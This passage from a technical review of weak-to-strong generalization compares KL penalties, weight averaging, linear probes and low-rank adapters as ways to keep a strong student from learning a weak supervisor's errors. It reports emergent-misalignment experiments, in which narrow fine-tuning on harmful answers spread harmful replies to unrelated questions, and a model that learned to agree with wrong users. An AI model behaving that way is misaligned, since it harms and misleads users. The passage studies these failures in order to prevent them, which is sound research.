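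Such guarantees depend on the student being unable to express some probabilities. Suppose the true probability is 0.8, the supervisor gives 0.3, and the student's features allow only values from 0.6 to 1. The student settles on 0.6, the closest it can get to the label. Its error is 0.09, compared with 0.53 for the supervisor. That improvement of 0.44 is larger than the disagreement between student and supervisor, which is 0.19. If the student could also express 0.3, it would copy the label exactly, the disagreement would be zero, and the result would not guarantee any improvement.

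In most settings Yao, Yang and colleagues tested, students trained with the reversed losses outperformed those trained with the standard ones, and they were more robust to noisy labels. But more data already helps with random noise, and the results don't show that reversing the divergence keeps a student from learning systematic errors it can easily represent.

A companion paper, *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), proves that in classification the student's error can differ from the supervisor's, in either direction, by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A KL penalty towards the prior can keep the two further apart, which raises the limit on improvement and harm equally, so disagreement alone isn't a sign of success. The paper also proves that a student that closely copies its supervisor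 will have a similar calibration error, which is the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. This matters because any Bayesian calculation needs probabilities that are about right.

### Penalties tested on flawed data

The most direct tests of a KL penalty on bad training data come from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning an assistant on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, using 5,400 examples of one subject at a time. To the cross-entropy loss they added λ times a KL penalty towards the original model, calculated on the same examples. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. The table gives the share of harmful replies, averaged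 over the four subjects:

| λ | Unrelated questions | Questions on the training subject |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | under 0.1% | 4.5% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 2.3% |

Kaczér and colleagues want a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second, because they treat the narrow behaviour as something a customer may legitimately want to teach. For weak supervision, the second figure should also be low, since it measures how much the model learned the errors in its labels. A light penalty of 0.03 cut the harm on unrelated questions by almost half but had little effect on the training subject, where the labels taught the behaviour directly.

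A heavier penalty also reduced how much the model learned from the bad labels. At λ = 0.1, the share of harmful replies on the training subject fell by nearly half, and a 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. These figures come from single runs. The experiment also included no good labels, so it can't show whether a student would still learn what is useful from a weak supervisor.

The same penalty can also stop a model from learning new meanings from correct labels. Kaczér and colleagues created arithmetic tasks in which the symbols had new meanings, for example with "+" and "×" swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions. With the penalty at λ = 0.1, accuracy was 0% or 1%, no better than before training. On the version with the usual meanings, accuracy was 48% with the penalty and 37% with ordinary fine-tuning.

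The penalty did better on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model got no exact matches, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the penalty reached 44.6%. The likely reason is that a KL penalty mainly protects confident beliefs, and the original model had confident, contrary beliefs about what "+" means but few firm beliefs about the Faroese answers.

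The KL penalty mainly slowed learning when a smaller Qwen model was trained by reinforcement learning on school maths problems, with a reward mostly for correct answers and the right format. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% with β = 0.1 and to 78% with β = 0.3, but fell to 61% with β = 1. The Bayesian formula can't explain that fall, because the optimal student under the formula never gets less reward on the training questions than the model it started from. Average reward on the test questions also fell, so training probably stopped well short of the optimum. β = 1 had no special meaning here, because the reward was not a log-likelihood and ran from −2.5 to 9.5 on a scale the researchers chose.

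A trainer can also apply the penalty to examples other than those with flawed labels. In *Selective generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice while penalizing changes in its predictions on about 300 separate examples of good replies. This penalty gave a better balance than the more sophisticated of the seven methods they compared, although some trade-off remained. Adding the good replies to the training data worked less well. Their explanation is that the replies came from elsewhere, so training on them taught the model that dataset's patterns, while the penalty kept the model close to its own earlier predictions.

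Their other experiment is closer to weak supervision, because the model learned a wrong rule from data that contained no wrong answers. They trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, including examples in which a user proposed a correct answer and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at maths but also learned to agree with users who were wrong. Anchoring examples about divisors prevented this on divisor questions, but examples about capital cities did not. So the penalty probably has to cover the same kind of question as the weak labels to stop a student from learning a supervisor's errors, and that is also where it is most likely to interfere with what the labels correctly teach.

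## Does averaging weights with the base model remove the supervisor's errors?

Weight averaging happens after training, so a developer can try every strength with a single fine-tuned student, whereas trying another strength of KL penalty requires training again. Averaging removes the supervisor's errors only if moving back towards the base model erases them faster than it erases what the student learned about the task. This happened with random errors in one image experiment, but almost nobody has checked whether it happens with the systematic errors of a real weak supervisor.

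### The method and its original results

Wortsman and colleagues' method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), starts with ordinary fine-tuning. It then sets each weight to (1 − α) times its original value plus α times its fine-tuned value. If α is 0.5, a weight that went from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.25. The result is one model of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run.

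Most of their tests used CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web to match pictures with text. CLIP can classify a photograph zero-shot by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". The team fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, then tested it on ImageNet and on five sets of less familiar images, including sketches, sculptures and photographs that an older classifier had got wrong.

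| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned (all layers) | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Average of the two, best α for each column | 87.1% | 77.4% |

Fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on unfamiliar images by nearly 5 points, and averaging its weights with the base model's raised it by more than that. The smaller gain on ImageNet is more relevant to weak supervision, because ImageNet's test images resemble the training images. Across seven datasets, averaging the two models equally (α = 0.5) raised accuracy on the fine-tuning task by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

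*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for a CLIP-style model fine-tuned on 200 bird species. Averaging the fine-tuned and base weights equally raised one score on held-out birds from 71.6 to 82.3, and the matching score on the training species from 91.1 to 91.5. This was a single run, and the labels were correct, as they were in the original WiSE-FT experiments.

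### Why averaging can work in a deep network

The simplest case is a student in which fine-tuning changes only the final linear layer. If g(x) stands for the features the network computes from input x, and W₀ and W₁ for the layer's weights before and after, the averaged model's output is

g(x)[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)g(x)W₀ + αg(x)W₁

So averaging the weights averages the two models' logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. This is equivalent to taking a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities.

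Suppose the original model gives "true" log odds of +2 on a yes-or-no question and the fine-tuned model gives it −1. Averaging the log odds with weight α on the fine-tuned model gives 2 − 3α, so the answer stays "true" until α passes two thirds. An even average gives the more confident model's answer. If both models give the same answer, no α between 0 and 1 can change it.

There is no such guarantee for deep networks. A tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if the weights are 1 and 1, or if they are −1 and −1. Averaging those two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network returns zero for every input. Similarly, averaging two large networks trained from different random starting weights typically gives a model no better than an untrained one.

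Averaging can work when the loss stays low all along the straight line between the two models. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, use a standard measure of this for two networks A and B with similar losses:

loss barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½[L(A) + L(B)]

where L is the loss and λ runs from 0 to 1. A barrier near zero means that the networks are "linearly connected". Fine-tuning often stays within a connected region of this kind. On ImageNet and the five other sets, Wortsman and colleagues found that the averaged model was always at least as accurate as the matching weighted average of the two models' accuracies.

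Some kinds of fine-tuning may move the weights out of the low-loss region around the original model. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP partly on masked images and found that an intermediate α no longer improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The paper suggests that the new weights may have left this region.

The method also needs a base model that can already attempt the task. CLIP can, and so can a language model that answers in ordinary words. A student with a new, randomly initialized output layer has no sensible starting answers to average with.

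### When the errors would fade first

WiSE-FT worked partly because each model was more confident on the images it was better suited to, so the average tended to follow the better-suited model. In tests with a linear classifier, the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, and the original was more confident on the less familiar images.

This pattern may not hold for weak labels, because their errors are in the training data, where fine-tuning makes the student most confident. If a student has learned a systematic error as firmly as the task, its confidence won't help averaging remove the error and keep the task.

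Suppose a base model answers 60% of questions correctly. Learning the whole task would add 30 points, and learning all the supervisor's errors would take away 20, so the fine-tuned student reaches 70%. Suppose also that the student has 50% of the task at α = 0.25, 80% at 0.5 and 95% at 0.75. The errors could lag behind, at 5%, 20% and 50%, or they could keep pace with the task. These two hypothetical cases give very different curves:

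| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors lag behind | 60% | 74% | 80% | 78.5% | 70% |
| Errors keep pace | 60% | 65% | 68% | 69.5% | 70% |

If the supervisor's errors lag, the halfway model is 10 points better than the fine-tuned student. If they keep pace, every step back towards the base model lowers accuracy, though the halfway model still scores 68%, above the 65% average of the base model and the student. Averaging helps only if some averaged model is more accurate than both of them, which an upward-bowing accuracy curve doesn't guarantee.

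*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) gives a measured curve much like the second one, for an encoder model fine-tuned to make decisions about text. Accuracy on six English test sets rose from 72.9% with the original weights to about 89.7% halfway between the two sets of weights and 92.6% with the fine-tuned weights. Averaging also made the model's confidence less reliable at some points along the line between them, where calibration error ranged from 2.9% to 31.2%, compared with 4.0% after fine-tuning.

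A very small peak in accuracy wouldn't show that averaging had removed any errors, because peaks also occur with correct labels. Kiss and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers separately and reordered the neurons of one to match the other. Moving a tenth of the way from one to the other raised accuracy by 0.18 points on average in their widest main setting. Moving the same distance in a random direction had no effect, which is evidence against the idea that any small change to the weights is useful regularization. When the team deleted 95% of the weights, accuracy fell from about 94.5% to 74.6%, and the gain grew to about 1.5 points. So a mediocre student might gain a point or so from averaging for reasons unrelated to its supervisor.

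In linear regression, averaging helps more readily, because the two models' errors can partly cancel without one model having to outweigh the other. If e₀ and e₁ are the errors in the base and fine-tuned weights, the averaged weights have an error of (1 − α)e₀ + αe₁. Suppose the squared lengths of e₀ and e₁ are 0.9 and 0.3. If the errors are orthogonal, the best choice is α = 0.75, which lowers the squared error from the fine-tuned model's 0.3 to 0.225. If their dot product is 0.3 or more, because the models share much of their error, no average beats the fine-tuned model.

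### Tests on wrong labels

The closest thing to a direct test comes from research on repairing models trained on bad data. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on images, some with random wrong labels, until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. They then measured accuracy along the line from the original weights to the final ones, using small photographs (CIFAR-10) and handwritten digits (MNIST).

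As α rose, the model first fit the correctly labelled images, and test accuracy went up. It fit the wrong labels later, and test accuracy fell. This is the first of the two hypothetical curves. With 40% random labels, the fully trained model scored 76.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.5% for one trained on only the correctly labelled images, so there was a lot of accuracy to recover.

Systematic errors are harder to remove than random ones. A model has to memorize random errors one by one, so it is likely to learn them late in training, whereas a systematic error may need only a small change to the weights. Mozafari and colleagues think the line between the base and fine-tuned weights roughly retraces training, which would make averaging a form of early stopping applied afterwards. If so, it would have the same limits as early stopping, which raised the PGR of Burns and colleagues' students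 by only about 5 to 15 points, even when they used true labels to choose the stopping point. But averaging isn't always equivalent to early stopping. With correct labels, WiSE-FT did better than models saved at various points in fine-tuning.

Mozafari and colleagues' main method targets more regular errors by moving the weights in a different direction. They briefly train the faulty model on a small set of wrongly labelled examples, record how the weights change, and subtract a multiple of that change. They tested this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image categories, with 40% noise that relabelled images of one category as a particular other one. The method raised accuracy from 60.5% to 82.2%, compared with 89.4% for a model trained without the wrong labels. Subtracting a random change of the same size gave only 60.6%. This suggests that learning the task and learning the errors change the weights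 in partly different directions. Moving straight back towards the base model shrinks both changes, so it may be a crude way to separate them.

Using this method on a weak supervisor would require examples of its typical mistakes, which can't be identified without some true answers. The method also helps less if the guess about the pattern of errors is wrong. On Clothing1M, a dataset with real labelling mistakes, the team assumed the mistakes were random and gained 2.8 points. Fine-tuning on correct labels for the same 1,000 images gained 5.2 points.

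Weak-to-strong experiments themselves offer little direct evidence. No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a language model on a real weak supervisor's answers and then measured accuracy along the line back to the base model. Burns and colleagues' test of weight averaging, which found no improvement, used a moving average of the weights during training:

average after step t = d × (previous average) + (1 − d) × (current weights)

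If this average starts at the base weights, they make up dᵗ of it after t steps. After 1,000 steps that is 37% when d = 0.999, but only 0.004% when d = 0.99. A moving average can therefore consist almost entirely of recent weights, all of which may already contain the supervisor's errors. So we can't tell from the null result whether averaging with the base model would work, though the result is mildly discouraging because a moving average was the only alternative that matched WiSE-FT in the CLIP experiments.

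CLIP would be a natural student for a direct test, and *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) comes close to one. Smaller image classifiers labelled pictures in 345 categories and several styles. On clip art, the supervisor scored 67.2%, and a linear probe fitted to its labels with ordinary cross-entropy scored 67.0%. The paper's own method represents each category by a vector, which starts as CLIP's representation of the caption "a photo of a" plus the category name, and trains only these vectors. It scored 73.1%, a PGR of 0.84.

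Starting from CLIP's zero-shot classifier may account for some of that gain. On quick sketches, which zero-shot CLIP handles badly, the method did no better than a probe trained on soft labels. But the method differed from the probes in other ways too. Li and colleagues also did not average the trained vectors with the original ones.

The original WiSE-FT tests used unfamiliar images with correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studied unfamiliar images with weak labels. Its supervisor was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then labelled corrupted versions, covering 19 kinds of visual corruption. On 11 of the 19, the strong student was less accurate than its supervisor. Averaging with a good zero-shot model might help in such cases, but the paper's image students were DINO models, which have no zero-shot answers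 for averaging to restore.

Research on model merging is mostly about averaging fine-tuned models with one another. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes "model soups", which average several models fine-tuned from the same starting point. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) applies merging to weak supervision by combining LoRA updates learned from several weak sources of preferences.

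Unlike averaging with the base model, merging students trained by different supervisors could shrink the errors peculiar to one supervisor without weakening what all the students learned about the task. If four students start from the same weights and the trainer averages them equally, a change that all four learned keeps its full strength, while a change that only one learned shrinks to a quarter. A misconception that all four supervisors share would therefore also keep its full strength.

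### Choosing α without true labels

Even if the curve has a peak, we still have to find the α that reaches it. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing else is known, which was close to the best value in many of their experiments. But when they fine-tuned only CLIP's final layer, using α = 0.5 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%. A fixed α also doesn't adjust for how good the base model is. With a linear head, a base model that is unsure of everything does no harm because it only shrinks the student's scores, but one that is confidently wrong can overturn correct answers.

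Another option is to pick the α whose answers best match held-out weak labels. This works if the errors are random. On yes-or-no questions where a fraction ρ of the labels is flipped at random, a student with accuracy a matches

ρ + a(1 − 2ρ)

of the labels on average. As long as ρ is below one half, the most accurate student also agrees with the labels most often. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tested the equivalent rule for early stopping on small networks with artificial label noise. Choosing when to stop with 1,000 noisy labels cost only about 0.8 points of accuracy on average.

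When the supervisor's errors are systematic, choosing α by agreement with the supervisor favours imitating those errors. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of questions. At α = 1, which means no averaging, the student repeats 95% of the supervisor's right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. At α = 0.5, it repeats 92% and 40%. Averaging raises the student's accuracy from 74% to 82% but lowers its agreement with the supervisor from 89% to 76%. Choosing by agreement would therefore select α = 1 and lose the gain in accuracy.

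Soft labels can help if they contain information that the supervisor lacks. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach*, face a similar choice when they combine zero-shot CLIP's outputs with those of a classifier trained on unlabelled images. They create soft labels by refining CLIP's predictions using similarities between images, which gives each image a probability for every category. For each possible weighting, they predict every training image's category using a classifier fitted without that image, then add up the soft-label probabilities of the predicted categories to estimate how many predictions are right.

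Choosing the weight this way beat a fixed weight of 0.8 on the trained classifier in all 18 settings, by 0.7 points on average and by up to 3.6. The chosen weights ranged from 0.72 to 1. Tang and colleagues prove that the average loss in accuracy from using the chosen weight is at most the soft labels' distance from the true probabilities.

That guarantee is of little use if the soft labels are the weak supervisor's own probabilities. The total is then highest when the student always picks the supervisor's preferred answer, so the method again rewards imitation, even if the supervisor's confidence is well calibrated. Mixing in the pretrained model's predictions would change this, but deciding how much to mix in is much the same problem as choosing α.

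Mozafari and colleagues choose how much of the error direction to subtract without using labels. They look at each image's nearest neighbours in the network's activations and prefer the setting at which neighbours most often receive the same predicted category, with a penalty if the model uses too few categories. Random errors give neighbours different predictions, so removing them raises the score, but a systematic error might not have this effect. If a supervisor gets every question with a negation wrong, a student that has learned the mistake could give the same wrong answer throughout a tight cluster and score very well.

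As with early stopping, the safest way to choose α is probably to test each setting on a small set of questions with carefully checked answers. Using the same questions for every α makes the comparisons more precise. If two settings give different answers on 10% of 400 checked questions, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is small enough to detect a 10-point peak like the one in the hypothetical curve, but too large to reliably detect gains of under 3 points, like those from WiSE-FT on the tasks its models were trained for.

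## Do linear probes and low-rank adapters learn the task without the errors?

A trainer can limit in advance what the student is able to learn, by freezing most of its network or allowing only small updates, whereas weight averaging undoes part of the training afterwards. The evidence gives little support to the idea that these limits let the student learn the task without the supervisor's errors. Freezing most of the network often keeps the student from learning part of the task as well, and a low-rank adapter can usually fit every error in the labels.

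### What frozen features allow

For a question x, a linear probe takes the frozen network's activations g(x) and predicts

P(true) = σ(w·g(x) + b)

where σ turns a score into a probability. Training changes only w and b, so the probe can combine the network's existing features only as a weighted sum.

For a probe that minimizes squared error and has plenty of data, we can work out exactly when this helps. Suppose the weak labels are t + e, where t is the truth and e is the supervisor's error. Each of these has a part that some weighted sum of the features can express ("in") and a remainder that no such sum can capture ("out"). The probe learns the "in" part of both, so the average squared errors are

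student: ‖t_out‖² + ‖e_in‖²

supervisor: ‖e_out‖² + ‖e_in‖²

The probe therefore beats its supervisor only if its features miss more of the supervisor's error than of the truth. Suppose the supervisor's squared error is 0.30 and the features miss 0.05 of the truth. If the features can express 0.10 of that 0.30, the probe's error is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, but if they can express 0.28, it is 0.33, which is higher than the supervisor's.

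Systematic errors often follow properties such as length or negation, which a large model almost certainly represents, so freezing the network is unlikely to stop a probe from learning them. With little data, a probe can even learn random mistakes. A probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 parameters, which is generally enough to fit any set of labels on 4,097 questions unless the trainer penalizes large weights.

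Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse students of this kind when some cases are unusual, such as a cow photographed in a desert instead of a pasture. In their setup, both supervisor and student have features that can express the truth exactly, but the student's features describe the background more simply, so it needs fewer examples. They prove that, given enough weak labels, the student always beats its supervisor if unusual cases are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels. If the proportions differ, the student can fail even with unlimited weak labels, and its advantage tends to shrink in proportion to the square of the difference. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident helped when the difference was large.

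### How full fine-tuning distorts features

The best-known argument for freezing the pretrained weights is in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), which shows that full fine-tuning can damage good features even when every label is correct.

Suppose a tiny network computes one pretrained feature, x₁ + x₂, and multiplies it by an output weight v. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the feature is already perfect and v should be 2. However, x₂ is zero in every training example. A linear probe, which trains only v, still learns v = 2 and is correct for every input, including those where x₂ is not zero.

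Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and the feature's weight on x₁ at the same time, and training ends when their product reaches 2. With very small steps, this happens at v ≈ 1.25 and a weight on x₁ of about 1.60. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is zero in every training example. The network then computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is right on the training examples and wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero. Stopping early doesn't help, because v never rises above 1.25.

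Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. It happens because the output layer starts far from good values, and the features change while it is being learned. Their remedy, LP-FT, fits a linear probe first and then fine-tunes the whole network from there. In the example, v would already be 2 after the first step, so fine-tuning would change nothing.

They tested the remedy on image classifiers, using six sets of familiar images and ten sets of shifted ones. In one case, the bears in the training images were black bears and sloth bears, and those in the shifted images were brown bears and polar bears. The average accuracies were:

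| Method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Early stopping didn't bring full fine-tuning up to the level of the probes here either. Even when the team used the shifted images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for the probes. On the animal dataset, LP-FT moved the features only about a twentieth as far as full fine-tuning did.

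Freezing the pretrained network had an advantage only when its features were good and the test data differed greatly from the training data. With a worse pretrained network, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the unfamiliar animals, compared with 66% for the probe. On new images collected in much the same way as the training set, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and the probe scored 82.7%.

### Why the remedy may not help with weak labels

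LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) was one of the regularizers that didn't help Burns and colleagues' student models. They hadn't fully tuned it, but there are good reasons to expect it to have a small effect with weak labels.

Their test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. On images like those in its training data, LP-FT had gained only 0.6 points over full fine-tuning, even with true labels. LP-FT also had less distortion to prevent on the text tasks, because the team didn't start the output layer at random. They built it from the weights the base model already used to predict the words "0" and "1".

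The second stage of LP-FT may also undo the benefit of the first, because full fine-tuning starts to learn whatever the probe failed to fit. With true labels, that is all part of the task, which the model should learn, but with weak labels it also includes every error that the frozen features couldn't express.

### How flawed labels can improve the features

A different experiment by Burns and colleagues is stronger evidence against freezing the network. On a subset of their text tasks, they compared several combinations of fine-tuning and probing, with these average accuracies:

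| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on true labels, base model frozen | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe on true labels | 78% |
| Full fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

The first figure shows how much freezing the model can reduce accuracy. Even with perfect labels, a probe on the last layer was 10 points less accurate than full fine-tuning, and probes trained on weak labels were even less accurate.

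The middle figure is surprising because fine-tuning on flawed labels made the true answer easier to read from the activations, closing 60% of the gap between the other two figures. If the network had learned only the supervisor's mistakes from the weak labels, a probe fitted afterwards should have done no better than one fitted to the base model. Freezing the network would have kept those mistakes out of its features, but it would also have prevented this improvement.

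The 78% accuracy was also noticeably higher than that of the student fine-tuned on weak labels alone. The two models differed only in the last layer, so some of the student's errors must have come from how it used its features, which supported better answers. A developer with a modest number of carefully checked answers could therefore fine-tune the network on the weak labels, then refit the last layer on the checked answers. Burns and colleagues suggest a version without checked answers, in which fine-tuning makes the concept more linear and a simpler probe-based method then extracts it.

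However, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the labels. Practice with the question format may have moved useful information to the last layer, and the experiment didn't include a student fine-tuned on scrambled labels to check this. The base model may also have represented the answers better in earlier layers. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because EleutherAI found that probes on the middle layers of Llama 3 8B were only a little better than probes on early or late layers. Probes at every depth did poorly on many datasets compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

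A student can still outperform its supervisor when its network is frozen and only a probe is trained. Burns and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with probes for both supervisor and student, and saw much the same patterns as with fine-tuning, although fine-tuning gave better results. The DINO image probes trained on AlexNet's labels also beat AlexNet comfortably.

### Probes that did worse than their supervisor

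In the CLIP experiments of Li and colleagues, the choice of loss decided whether a probe beat its supervisor. They fitted one set of probes with ordinary cross-entropy and another with a distillation loss, which matches the supervisor's full set of probabilities after softening them:

| Style of image | Supervisor | Cross-entropy probe | Distillation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.2% | 67.0% | 70.7% |
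| Infographics | 31.7% | 30.6% | 35.8% |
| Paintings | 67.9% | 64.9% | 68.3% |
| Quick sketches | 46.7% | 45.6% | 48.2% |
| Photographs | 85.1% | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| Other sketches | 52.3% | 55.3% | 59.9% |

The cross-entropy probes were less accurate than their supervisor on five of the six styles. Li and colleagues attribute results like these to overfitting to the supervisor. Overfitting can't fully explain them, because a perfect copy would have matched the supervisor's accuracy, so a probe that scores lower must be making mistakes of its own. Lack of data is a likely cause, since the clip art probes had only about 27 training images for each of 345 categories. The supervisor's full probabilities contain more information per image, which may be why the distillation probes did better.

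The same kind of probe improved much more on its supervisor when the supervisor was worse. On clip art, four supervisors scored between 51.3% and 60.0%, and the cross-entropy probes trained on their labels scored between 62.2% and 64.7%, for gains of 4.8 to 10.9 points. A fifth supervisor scored 69.5%, and its probe gained nothing. So CLIP's frozen features filtered out many errors, but the probe also seems to have had its own accuracy limit, which the fifth supervisor had already reached.

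Training fewer parameters didn't filter out more errors. Li and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP unchanged and learns only a few vectors that go in front of each category's name. Trained with cross-entropy, it averaged 55.4% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for the probe and 58.5% for the supervisors. Their own method, which starts from CLIP's captions, averaged 64.7%. It trains one vector per category, as a probe does, so the number of trainable parameters can't explain why it did better than the probe.

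### How much a low-rank adapter can store

Low-rank adaptation does let the features change. It adds a trainable product to each pretrained matrix W:

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scale. In the earlier example of a rank-8 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, which makes only 65,536 trainable numbers.

Even a low-rank update is large compared with the information in a set of weak labels. Ten thousand yes-or-no labels contain at most 10,000 bits, while a single rank-8 update has more than six trainable parameters per label.

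To measure how much an adapter can store, Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on frozen language models to memorize sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so every sequence carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Knowing one random sequence doesn't help to predict another, so any improvement in predicting a sequence had to come from information stored about it.

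On a small model, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable number, compared with about 4 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on two larger Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5. At 2 bits per number, the rank-8 update to one matrix could hold about 131,000 bits, 13 times as much as all 10,000 labels. Adapters usually cover many matrices, and a rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trainable numbers, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025).

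This storage hardly depends on what the model knew beforehand. Tan and colleagues' adapter stored 3.23 bits per number on a network with random weights, slightly more than the 2.96 on the pretrained network (in both cases they also trained a single number that scaled the output). So low rank doesn't by itself tie a student to its pretrained beliefs.

These figures are upper limits from long training runs, and a badly placed adapter can store much less. On the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, an adapter on the attention layers stored 0.53 bits per parameter, while one of about the same size on the MLP layers stored 2.27. With a higher learning rate, the attention adapter stored nothing.

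A tighter limit on capacity would mostly prevent the adapter from learning random errors, which are less worrying than systematic ones. Suppose 20% of 10,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, recording which labels are wrong takes about 7,200 bits. If they all follow one of 1,000 properties that the model already represents, identifying that property takes about 10 bits, so an adapter too small to learn the random errors could still learn the systematic ones.

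### Tests of rank

Early comparisons with full fine-tuning, such as *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), suggested that LoRA limits how much a model learns. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, has since argued that LoRA learns less mainly on very large datasets, which exceed what the adapter can store.

Its own experiments covered ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On small and medium-sized datasets for instruction-following and reasoning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning, provided the adapter covered all layers and had a suitable learning rate (about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning). Low-rank adapters learned as efficiently as full fine-tuning at first, then more slowly as they ran out of capacity. The tests didn't use weak labels, but an adapter that fits good labels as efficiently as full fine-tuning can probably fit a supervisor's learnable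 mistakes about as well.

That fits preliminary tests by Burns and colleagues, in which low-rank updates didn't help at any rank they tried. EleutherAI's students beat their supervisors with rank-8 adapters, but EleutherAI didn't compare them with fully fine-tuned students, so this result isn't evidence that low rank helped.

Thinking Machines Lab also found that, with the usual scaling, learning curves at the start of training are almost identical whatever the rank. An adapter can be seen as the average of r rank-1 updates, each with the same expected first step, so the adapter's expected first step doesn't depend on r. Changing the rank might therefore make almost no difference in a short run on a small set of weak labels.

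*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026), however, tested adapters of different ranks at several noise rates and found that the lower ranks could not fully memorize noisy labels. This is compatible with the capacity count, because an adapter in a real training run can store far less than its limit, as the attention adapters did. The result is encouraging for errors that a student has to memorize one by one, but less relevant to a weak supervisor's systematic errors, which a student can learn as a rule.

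### Which errors are easy to learn

The number of trainable weights matters less than which patterns those weights make easy to learn. Let gᵢ be the gradient for question i, a list showing how much the student's score on that question would change if each trainable weight changed slightly. A small training step on question j changes the score on question i roughly in proportion to

K(i, j) = gᵢ · gⱼ

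Suppose K is 0.8 for two questions that both contain a negation, and 0.1 if only one of them does. Each wrong label on a negated question then pushes the student towards the wrong answer on other negated questions, with eight times the effect it has on questions without a negation. The student will quickly learn a supervisor's consistent mistake on negations, but correct labels on similar questions mostly cancel out errors that are scattered at random.

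Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work indicating that LoRA leaves these products roughly unchanged if it covers all the layers. In that case, an error that is easy to learn in full fine-tuning is about as easy to learn with an adapter, at least early in training. For a linear probe, gᵢ is just the question's activations, so K(i, j) measures how similar the two questions' activations are in the pretrained network. Freezing the network can therefore change what a student learns much more than using a low-rank adapter does. Whether this helps depends on whether the pretrained activations group questions by their answers or by the features that mislead the supervisor.

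The training method can also keep errors out. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter by imitating given answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own answers when they were right. At the same accuracy on three-digit addition, the adapter stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples under imitation as under reinforcement learning. They also hid two-digit secrets in the answers to some training examples. The adapter stored 92% of the information in these secrets under imitation and none under reinforcement learning, because the model rarely produced a secret that could be rewarded.

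A student trained this way on a weak supervisor's judgements would be unlikely to learn a strange mistake that it would almost never make on its own. But it would easily give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question or repeat a popular misconception. If the supervisor rewarded those answers, the student could learn them however small its adapter was.

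## Do blended targets beat the weak labels and the model's own predictions?

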